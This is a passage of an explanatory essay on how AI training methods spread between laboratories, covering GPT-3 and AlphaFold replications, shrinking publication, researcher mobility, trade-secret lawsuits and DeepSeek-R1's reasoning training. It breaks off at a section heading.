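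DeepMind was already enlarging its language models, but Geoffrey Irving, a senior member of the Gopher project, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Google was slower, finishing PaLM about 18 months after OpenAI's paper. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 brought the work at both laboratories forward by six months, with a 90 percent interval from one to 18 months.

The paper alone may not have persuaded people. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 to 2 percent of their later peak for six weeks after the paper came out. They rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when early users of the online interface began posting examples of the model writing working software. A company that sells access to a model shows what its method can achieve, even if it publishes nothing about how the method works.

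Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months earlier, and that DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months earlier. Both leaders delayed partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thinks that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have built a model with GPT-3's abilities or discovered the underlying scaling curve about six months later, again with an interval from one to 18 months.

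This estimate rests partly on judgment and partly on how far GPT-3 was ahead of the trend in training compute, which Cottier puts at 11 months. The estimate for DeepMind and Google is the same one, so it is not independent support. If the estimate is roughly right, secrecy could have gained OpenAI about half a year over the best-equipped laboratories. Secrecy would not have set back developers that could not pay for the compute, because they could not yet use the insight.

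### AlphaFold 2: part of the method, a fraction of the compute

AlphaFold 2 took about 3×10^21 operations to train, according to Epoch AI, a hundredth of GPT-3's total. It predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, and DeepMind entered it in CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest held every two years. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains that the organizers give each team the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public and typically allow three weeks for a prediction. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, about as accurate as a laboratory measurement. On the hardest proteins, AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80, while the next best predictions scored below 60.

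DeepMind outlined its method at the CASP14 conference around the start of December 2020 but did not publish the details until the following July. David Baker's group at the University of Washington, which had come second, set out to build something similar. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five things they had learned from the presentation:

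- The network started from the raw sequences of related proteins, not from statistics calculated from them.
- It used attention, the Transformer's mechanism for relating distant positions to each other.
- It passed information back and forth between the sequence and a map of distances between amino acids.
- A further component adjusted the positions of the atoms directly.
- DeepMind trained all these parts together, from the input sequence to the final structure.

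The group did not know AlphaFold 2's exact architecture, the formula that scored errors during training or several of DeepMind's training techniques. It tried many combinations of the five ideas. Its first version, with one track for sequence and one for distances, beat its contest entry. It then added a third track for the positions of atoms, so that all three kinds of information could influence each other throughout the network, whereas AlphaFold 2 dealt with atomic positions only after it processed the other two. The resulting program, RoseTTAFold, was therefore partly a copy and partly a new design.

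The group's paper appeared on July 15, 2021, about seven and a half months after the conference and on the same day as DeepMind's full account, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. RoseTTAFold was already working by May 15, when it began competing in a continuous public test, and it outperformed every other server there over the next five weeks. *RoseTTAFold* (2021), the announcement from Baker's Institute for Protein Design, reported that scientists had submitted more than 4,500 proteins to the institute's server in a month. The group also published its code.

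RoseTTAFold was still less accurate than AlphaFold 2. On the CASP14 proteins, it had an average TM-score of 80.3 percent, compared with 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2, according to figures Epoch AI read off a chart. TM-score measures how closely a predicted shape matches the true one. By Cottier's 2 percent standard, RoseTTAFold would not count as a replication. Baek and colleagues suggest that limited hardware may explain part of the difference. Their chips had too little memory for large proteins, so they trained the network on fragments. DeepMind also reported running several chips for days to make a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold took about ten minutes on one gaming card after an initial database search.

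Epoch AI estimates that training RoseTTAFold took 1.4×10^21 operations, about half as many as AlphaFold 2. The estimate assumes that 64 V100 chips ran for four weeks at 30 percent of their peak speed. It implies a peak of about 30 trillion operations a second per chip, the V100's ordinary rate for 16-bit numbers. The chip's special units for matrix calculations can reach 125 trillion. If the group ran those units at 30 percent of their peak, the total would be nearly 6×10^21, or twice AlphaFold 2's. It is therefore uncertain which program used more compute, but either amount was within a university's reach. Four weeks on 64 chips would cost about $130,000 at about $3 per chip-hour, a typical cloud price in 2022, and Microsoft donated computing time to the group.

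### Two cases side by side

The first replication of GPT-3 took 23 months, even though a detailed paper was available from the first day, while Baker's group came close to AlphaFold 2 in seven and a half months with only a conference talk to work from. The difference in compute fits these times much better than the difference in available information, which should have made GPT-3 faster to copy. The compute explanation also fits the earlier case of GPT-2, which two students copied in six months with $50,000 of donated computing time, although OpenAI had withheld the training code and data.

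Other differences could explain the gap. Baker's group was already the second best in the world at predicting protein structures, while EleutherAI's founders were mostly programmers and hobbyists. Until July 2021, biologists who wanted to use a program like AlphaFold 2 had to build one, but most people who wanted GPT-3 could pay to use it, so fewer had reason to build their own. The standard for a successful copy also differed. RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2, and a language model that trailed GPT-3 by as much might have appeared well before May 2022.

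Cottier warns that the study generalizes from a few models of one type, and that many of its estimates could be wrong by a factor of several. When a reader asked why image generators had spread faster than GPT-3, Cottier again cited compute. Training Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, took about a sixth as many operations as training GPT-3 and used newer chips, which made it perhaps 36 times cheaper. But the reader had picked image generators because they spread quickly, so a fair test of this explanation would also need cheap models that nobody managed to copy, and case studies of those are rare.

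## 2023 to 2026: laboratories publish less

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 explained most of the method, but its report on GPT-4 three years later disclosed very little. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a Transformer trained to predict the next token in public and licensed data, then refined with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer further training. OpenAI withheld the details of the architecture, including the number of parameters, along with the hardware, the amount of compute, the training method and how it assembled the data. It cited competition and the safety implications of large models.

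Rivals could still learn something from the report. OpenAI had trained much smaller models in the same way and fitted a curve to their errors:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the model's final error, C is the compute used, and c is the error that remains however much compute a developer adds. The exponent b is negative, so the error falls as compute grows. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's error from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It plotted compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so the graph did not reveal the total. Competitors therefore learned that a huge training run could be a predictable investment, but they had to work out for themselves how to do one.

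A month earlier, in February 2023, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, had told staff to hold off sharing their work with the outside world, according to a Washington Post article excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Until then, Dean had run the department like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. Under the new policy, researchers could release a paper only after Google had a chance to use the findings in its products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which draws on the same article.

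Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules by April 2025, when the Financial Times interviewed seven of its current and former scientists. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) excerpts the Financial Times article. "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to release ideas that competitors could exploit, or results that made its Gemini models look worse than others. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper for general use today. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports DeepMind's reply that it remained committed to publishing research.

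The effect of a six-month embargo depends on whether followers learn the method some other way. In the first example of the lag formula, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute trailed by 13.8 months. If it learned every method six months later than in that example, it would trail by 16.4 months. DeepMind's embargo covers only some papers from one company, so it probably adds much less to the lag.

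### Scores for openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about building, testing and distributing their main models. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025.

Those three averages are not strictly comparable. Much of the rise in 2024 came from a new procedure, in which companies sent the researchers reports that included information they had never made public. In 2025 the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. Comparing each company with itself removes the effect of the changing sample, but not of the changing indicators. Between 2024 and 2025, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Some companies also stopped disclosing particular facts. AI21 Labs, for example,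 disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

Even a perfectly consistent index of this kind would be only a rough guide to how algorithmic insights spread. Most of the indicators concern data, energy, risks, users and policies, and only a handful concern architecture or training methods. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open-weight models, averaged only 30 points, although DeepSeek has published some of the most detailed accounts of new training methods.

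Some of the companies that had released their models' weights became more guarded in 2026. In April, Epoch AI described Alibaba as leaning further towards closed releases and Meta as backing away from the open strategy that Mark Zuckerberg had defended in July 2024. Meta still planned to offer open versions of its next models eventually. An Epoch AI table lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, from May, as available only through an online interface, and the main 2026 models of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu AI as open-weight. Baidu had earlier moved in the opposite direction and opened its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek's example. When a company withholds weights, outsiders cannot read the architecture from the released files, though the company can still publish its methods.

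### Would the secrets last?

In early April 2023, a Google engineer circulated an internal memo arguing that secrecy would fail. Fortune (2023) identifies the engineer as Luke Sernau. The memo leaked a month later, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, stating that they disagreed with it.

Sernau thought Google had "no secret sauce". Its researchers regularly left for other companies, so he assumed competitors knew whatever Google knew. He also thought language model research had become so cheap that outsiders would find their own improvements, making anything Google kept secret less valuable. He therefore expected open-source developers to overtake both Google and OpenAI.

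The evidence came from the weeks after the weights of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, leaked in early March 2023. Hobbyists and universities improved the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. If a layer's weights form a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, the correction can be the product of two thin tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. That leaves about 66,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. Sernau put the cost of such an update at about $100. Researchers at Berkeley made a model called Koala in this period for about the same price. In a comparison with ChatGPT, users preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time.

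Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made nearly the opposite forecast a year later. In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that open models were good only because companies had published almost everything until a couple of years earlier. He wrote that the leading laboratories had since stopped publishing and that nearly all important progress now took place inside them. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default, with secrets equivalent to having 10 to 100 times more compute. He also expected the gaps between laboratories, between countries, and between closed and open models to widen considerably.

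The size of that advantage follows from Aschenbrenner's estimate that better methods raise efficiency about threefold (half an order of magnitude) a year. At that rate, two years of progress that nobody else has learned or rediscovered gives a laboratory a tenfold advantage, and four years gives it a hundredfold advantage. Aschenbrenner also thought developers might need a new kind of training once they ran out of text, in which case a laboratory that didn't know the new method could be stuck however many chips it had.

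The forecast depended on the laboratories keeping their secrets. Aschenbrenner thought they were failing badly, because thousands of people had access to the most important ideas and some discussed them at parties in San Francisco.

### How long GPT-4 stayed ahead

GPT-4 is the best early test of both forecasts because OpenAI withheld its method from the start. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024. *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken* (Willison, 2024) lists four models, released by four companies within four weeks, that came close to GPT-4 or surpassed it: Google's Gemini 1.5, Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus and Inflection-2.5. Willison based this judgment partly on benchmarks and partly on the impressions of frequent users.

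The 352 days are the time between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so it had the model for about a year and a half before a competitor released a better one. Nobody outside Anthropic knows exactly how long Claude 3 Opus was ready before its release.

OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3, but the first model of similar quality from another company, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1-Jumbo, came 15 months later. Competitors matched GPT-4 in less than 12 months with almost no information about its method, even though it was a much larger project. Withholding the method therefore cannot have been the main obstacle to catching up. The most likely explanation for the faster catch-up is that ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had persuaded investors and executives to pay for such models, which few had been willing to do in 2020.

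Sernau was therefore right that secrecy would not protect OpenAI's lead for long, but wrong about who would end it. None of Willison's four models had open weights. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a set of unusual machine learning tasks, the first open model to match GPT-4 was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4. Meta used about 3.8×10^25 operations to train it, over a hundred times as many as OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Sernau had expected cheap, quick improvements to small models to matter more than size, and had compared those models, mostly on casual conversation, with the version of ChatGPT that came before GPT-4.

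Open models have stayed behind since then. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated their average lag at three months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on.

The evidence so far also goes against Aschenbrenner's prediction of widening gaps. Seventeen models took the lead on the index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest lead after GPT-4's was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1, whose training OpenAI also kept secret. These figures are for individual models, so they understate how long companies led. OpenAI's o1-mini led for the 96 days before o1, so OpenAI was ahead for at least 194 days, which is still far short of a lead of years.

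Comparing countries provides a stricter test. Zhipu AI, which has far less compute than the American leaders, released its open-weight GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The model scored 152.7 on the index, just below the 153.4 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from seven months earlier. If secrets gave American laboratories another tenfold advantage on top of a tenfold gap in compute, the formula would predict a lag of 22 months with methods improving threefold a year, or 15 months with methods improving tenfold. Both are at least twice the observed lag. Benchmark tuning, distillation and unreleased American models may make the gap look smaller than it is, but their effect would have to be large for the secrets to be worth that much.

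None of this refutes the conditional part of Aschenbrenner's argument, because the gap would also have stayed small if the secrets leaked, as the essay warned they would. The lags alone don't show whether a secret leaked, was discovered independently, or was never worth much.

### Three methods that anyone could read about

While American companies published less, Chinese developers continued to describe their methods in detail. DeepSeek introduced two of the most widely used methods, GRPO and multi-head latent attention. The Muon optimizer came from the American researcher Keller Jordan and several collaborators, but the Chinese company Moonshot showed that it worked in larger models.

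GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from the rewards they earn. A reward means little until the developer knows how well the model usually does on that question. The older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate this, and that network is often as large as the model itself. GRPO does without it. The model answers the same question many times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

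advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) saves memory when a model is in use. To write the next word, a Transformer uses two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier word, and it normally stores them all. MLA compresses them into one short list per word and layer, from which the model can recover what it needs. In DeepSeek-V2, the first model with MLA, this list has 576 numbers. Ordinary attention with the same dimensions would store 32,768, or 57 times as many. A chip can therefore serve more users at once or handle longer texts.

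Muon replaces Adam for most of a network's weights. It calculates the adjustments to a whole table of weights together, whereas Adam sizes each weight's adjustment separately. A few directions of change usually dominate the table's adjustments, and Muon evens out the directions so that the network also learns from the weaker ones. In Moonshot's tests, training with Muon needed about half as much compute as training with a standard version of Adam.

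| Method | First public description or code | Early use by another developer | Months | Use in another developer's large model | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | DeepSeek, February 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math, September 2024 | 7 | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, April 2025 | 14 |
| MLA | DeepSeek, May 2024 | MiniCPM3-4B, from the Chinese group OpenBMB, September 2024 | 4 | Moonshot's Kimi K2, July 2025 | 14 |
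| Muon | Jordan and collaborators, October 2024 | Moonshot's Moonlight, February 2025 | 4 | Moonshot's Kimi K2, July 2025 | 9 |

The early delays of four to seven months are within the range for Adam, the Transformer and the other two methods from the 2010s, and the same cautions apply. Published methods apparently spread about as fast in 2024 as a decade earlier. Use in a large model took another five to ten months. Moonshot needed part of that time to fix a fault in Muon that appeared only at larger scale, where some of the numbers inside the attention layers grew out of control.

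All the adopters in the table are Chinese. This may reflect which companies disclose their methods more than which companies use these ones, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could have adopted any of the three without disclosing it.

### Why companies publish, and who benefits

Laboratories publish partly to recruit, because researchers build their reputations on papers and many prefer an employer that lets them publish. DeepMind's restrictions may have hurt its recruitment. Nolan reports that, according to an analysis by the data company Zeki, DeepMind's share of research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Zeki's researchers suggested that the publication rules had contributed, but they showed only that the decline coincided with the rules. Current and former staff also mentioned rivals' pay,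 the prospect of valuable shares elsewhere and low morale. More of DeepMind's departing researchers went to Anthropic than to any other company. Wan and colleagues place Anthropic in the same middle group for transparency as Google, so a wish for openness is unlikely to explain most of the moves.

Publishing can also lead outsiders to improve a company's work. Sernau considered Meta the clear winner from the LLaMA leak, because thousands of people were improving a model with Meta's architecture and the company could use their work in its own products. Reputation matters most to a company few people have heard of, such as DeepSeek in early 2024.

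Companies have stronger reasons to stop publishing as they get closer to the lead and have more revenue to protect. When a leader publishes, its rivals gain a method they lack, but a follower's paper often describes something the leader already knows or can easily test. Legal risk is another reason to withhold details of training data. Willison was not surprised that none of the four companies that caught up with GPT-4 described its data, given the lawsuits over copyrighted text.

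Publishing their methods does not necessarily help followers catch up, because, as Epoch AI points out, the companies with the most compute can read the same papers. By the lag formula, a follower that kept a twofold gain like Muon's to itself would cut its lag by about three months, but only until the leader adopted the method too. MLA may help the leader more in absolute terms, because the company with the most users saves the most memory.

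## 2023 to 2026: researchers change employers and take knowledge with them

Researchers who leave a company that has stopped publishing can still take its methods to their next employer. They can also pass on knowledge that most papers omit. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), a paper on the productivity effects of AI hiring, lists technical insights, ways of using tools and rules of thumb for making a system work, most of which people learn by working at a capable firm.

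Knowledge of failed experiments may be the most valuable knowledge that researchers take with them. Suppose a laboratory has ten plausible ideas for improving a model, and only one works at full scale. Finding it by testing the ideas in random order takes 5.5 tests on average, but a new colleague who has seen the other nine fail can identify it immediately. Each avoided test saves compute, so the hire can partly make up for a shortage of chips.

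A new hire may also know which settings work in a very large model. Connor Leahy's copy of GPT-2 performed badly after he guessed some settings wrong, and the Muon optimizer had a fault that appeared only at larger scale. But Cottier's estimate for GPT-3 suggests that knowing the settings saves only a modest amount of compute.

Third, a researcher can bring confidence that an approach is worth the cost, which DeepMind and Google lacked before GPT-3. Someone who has watched a method succeed can make the case for it to a new employer. Gossip between laboratories can have a similar effect, as did the rumors that preceded OpenAI's o1.

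### How quickly secrets leaked in other industries

The economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic study of these leaks in 1985, using data from 100 American firms. *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System* (Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen, 2021) describes the firms as a random sample of those with high research spending in 13 manufacturing industries. Rivals generally knew within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop something, and within about a year they knew in detail how a new product or process worked.

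The first example of the lag formula assumed a six-month delay. If the delay were a year, the late arrival of methods would account for 5.3 months of the follower's lag instead of 2.7.

In an earlier study of 48 new products, Mansfield and colleagues found that competitors had imitated about 60 percent of the patented ones within four years. The two studies used different samples, but together they suggest that rivals often understood a product well before they could sell their own version.

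Mansfield's figures are probably rough. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen used a 2014 survey that asked Belgian firms similar questions, and the firms could easily say whether information had leaked but struggled to estimate how long it took. Mansfield's figures also combine job changes with every other route, such as shared suppliers or taking a product apart. Citations give much longer delays. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* found that the most common lag before one firm's scientific paper cited another's was 3.3 years, compared with 4.8 years for technology. But a citation appears only after the second firm has done its own research and written it up.

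Research on non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a rival for a period after leaving, better isolates the effect of job changes. California courts generally refuse to enforce these agreements. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) found that college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters in other states. Rates elsewhere in California were similar to Silicon Valley's, and outside the computer industry Californians changed employers no more often than other Americans. The law may explain part of the difference, but California's computer industry could also differ in other ways.

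Michigan provides a stronger test because it ended its ban on enforcing non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed a set of older statutes. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) compared how often inventors changed jobs before and after the repeal, using states with no such change as a control group. The study also allowed for changes in the car industry, which dominated Michigan's economy. Enforcement reduced mobility, especially among inventors whose skills were specific to one firm or a narrow technical field.

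Enforcing non-competes also affected where people went. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) found that technical professionals in Michigan became more likely than similar workers in other states to switch industries, and that those who switched earned less. Other skilled workers left for states that did not enforce non-competes, especially people whose work was more collaborative and influential.

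OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, where the rules make it easiest for staff to join a competitor.

### Moves between the leading laboratories

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) analyzed career records for its annual report on technology workers. Fortune (2025) reported that SignalFire found engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to one in Anthropic's favor. This may be partly because OpenAI and DeepMind had more engineers to lose.

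That summer, Meta recruited for a new unit called Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg often made personal offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to a news report excerpted by OODA Loop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined to match Meta's highest offers, saying it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, the following April. Meta already had one of the world's largest stocks of chips, so it could use the knowledge these researchers brought at full scale.

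The most recent figures come from the data company Zeki, which used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan reports that of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. These three companies, which all have very large compute budgets, hired 60 percent of those who left. The table combines Zeki's figures with SignalFire's estimates of how many recent hires stayed.

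| Employer | Arrivals per departure | Annual growth in research and engineering staff | Hires from the previous two years still employed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |

DeepMind's ratio had been about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. Zeki also describes a net loss of expertise in language models and systems that handle several kinds of data, because these specialists made up 19.2 percent of leavers but only 15.6 percent of joiners. But these are shares, not numbers of people, and with two arrivals for every departure, DeepMind would hire about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost.

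Individual departures may matter more than the totals. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer and lead the Gemini models, left Google for OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic within a day, and two more AlphaFold researchers soon followed.

### Former staff start companies

Other researchers left to start their own laboratories. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Some had co-written the GPT-3 paper and OpenAI's 2020 paper on how a model's error falls with scale. Arthur Mensch of DeepMind founded Mistral in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix of Meta. Mensch had worked on Chinchilla, and the other two on LLaMA.

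Both companies were among the four that Willison credited with catching up with GPT-4 in early 2024. The other two were Google and Inflection, and two of Inflection's three founders had come from DeepMind. Mistral caught up only about ten months after its founding, which would be hard to explain if its founders had learned everything from papers.

But the founders can't have brought the full method for GPT-4. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI well before it finished training that model, and Mistral's founders came from other companies. Later recruits may have filled in some details. The founders probably contributed mainly their experience with earlier large models and a reputation that attracted investors. All three startups raised hundreds of millions of dollars or more, much of it for compute.

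Researchers have continued to leave their employers to start new companies. David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, who had told Google's researchers in 2023 to hold off sharing their work, left with three senior colleagues to start Discovery Loop.

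### Trade-secret law

Without enforceable non-competes, a California company must rely mainly on trade-secret law to stop a former employee from helping a rival. The law protects confidential information such as code and unpublished designs, but not a worker's general skill. Lawyers interviewed in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* said companies were turning to trade-secret suits because competition for engineers was fierce and other legal protection for AI technology was limited.

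Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had obtained confidential information, including source code, by hiring xAI staff. A judge dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026. The revised complaint concerned a presentation that an xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that OpenAI lagged in reinforcement learning and other late stages of training, and wanted the methods used for Grok 4.

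Judge Rita Lin dismissed that version on June 15, 2026, and barred xAI from filing it again. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Lin found that asking candidates about past work was routine and did not show that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal secrets. OpenAI says Li never worked there. xAI's separate suit against Li, who denies wrongdoing, was still pending then.

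Apple and OpenAI are still in court over trade secrets. Apple sued in July 2026, accusing OpenAI and two former Apple employees of misusing secrets about consumer devices. OpenAI countersued on November 27, alleging that a worker who spent six months at OpenAI had taken its device plans back to Apple. Apple denies using that employee to obtain secrets. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure of 400 employees who have left Apple to join it. The case shows how many people can move between rivals, but it does not concern methods for training models.

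The best-known criminal case involved knowledge about compute. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and began taking confidential files in 2022, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said the files described the hardware and software that let Google's data centers train large models. Some contained chip designs. Such files might help a company build or run a large cluster, but the company would still need the chips.

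In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the trade-secret convictions but threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and nearly $190,000 in restitution. He is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

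Courts can punish a researcher for copying files more easily than they can stop one from using memories of which experiments failed. A former employer would struggle to prove that a researcher skipped a bad idea because of something learned in the old job.

### Which employers gain

If researchers mostly move from leaders to followers, mobility should narrow the gap between them. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much of the movement goes to employers that already attract many people. It traces moves out of AI jobs from 2010 to 2022, using a database of about 535 million employment records. The 10 percent of firms with the most arrivals received 73 percent of all arrivals in 2022, up from 55.8 percent in 2010.

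This concentration is not unique to AI, because the top tenth also received about 83 percent of arrivals from other kinds of job. The leading group changed more often in AI, so newcomers can enter it. In the United States, 72.6 percent of the most central firms in the network of AI moves were still in that group a year later, compared with 90.5 percent in the network for other jobs. The study includes banks, retailers and carmakers as well as AI laboratories. It counts only moves between firms based in the same region, so it can't show how many researchers moved between the United States and China.

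DeepSeek apparently did not need many people from American laboratories. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of 201 researchers credited on the company's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had been affiliated with an American institution at some point. That second figure probably overstates how much frontier knowledge DeepSeek gained through hiring, because studying at an American university is very different from working at OpenAI or Google.

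It would also have trouble outbidding the American companies. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a month, usually for 14 months' pay a year, or about $100,000 to $200,000. Epoch AI says the gap is roughly twofold even after adjusting for purchasing power, but it may be smaller, because the ratio is only about 2.3 at market exchange rates, using the midpoint of DeepSeek's range. Pay is one likely reason most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

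Researchers also move to developers with much less compute. Some have left OpenAI for Mistral, for example. But many others leave universities for industry, and all four employers in the table hired more people than they lost. Some of the new hires were probably recent graduates who knew few secrets, but others would have brought ideas from smaller developers.

Net flows of researchers can understate what followers learn, because one well-informed person may be enough to pass on a method, and the old employer still has the method after that person leaves. But even hires who knew all of the leader's current methods could not remove the part of a follower's lag that comes from having less compute. They could shorten that part only by bringing something the leader did not use, or by helping the follower avoid enough failed experiments to free chips for training. When two companies have similar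 amounts of compute, the lag comes entirely from getting methods later, so frequent moves between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta may help explain why none of them stayed ahead for long after GPT-4.

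## September 2024 to 2025: other laboratories reproduce reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, on September 12, 2024, and kept most of its method secret. Nineteen weeks later, DeepSeek released a model that scored about as well as the finished o1, along with its weights and a paper explaining how it was trained.

Before it answers, a reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, which is often thousands of words long. Earlier language models could also produce one if a user asked them to work step by step, but they had mostly learned from human solutions, and people rarely write down their false starts. Developers train reasoning models to produce whatever working leads to a correct answer.

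### Training on answers that a program can check

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure in detail. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model that had gone through pre-training and nothing else, and repeated four steps 10,400 times:

1. The training program picks 32 questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with a numerical result or programming tasks that come with tests.
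2. The model writes 16 answers to each question, each with its own chain of thought.
3. A simple set of rules gives each answer one reward for being correct and another for separating the working from the final answer. The rules ignore the quality of the working.
4. DeepSeek's GRPO method compares the 16 rewards for each question and adjusts the weights to favor the better answers.

If all 16 answers to a question are equally bad, comparing them gives the model nothing to learn from. The method therefore needs a starting model that occasionally solves some of the problems.

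During training, DeepSeek tracked the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, and it rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The model's chains of thought became longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start. DeepSeek had not trained the model on examples of self-correction at this stage, though the pre-training text included a lot of worked mathematics and code.

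The resulting model, R1-Zero, wrote solutions that were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base, trained it on a few thousand readable examples, and then alternated reinforcement learning with further training on about 800,000 selected answers. Training R1-Zero and R1 to reason took 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. That excludes salaries, experiments on smaller models, and the roughly $5.3 million that V3's pre-training would have cost at the same rate.

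### What OpenAI disclosed

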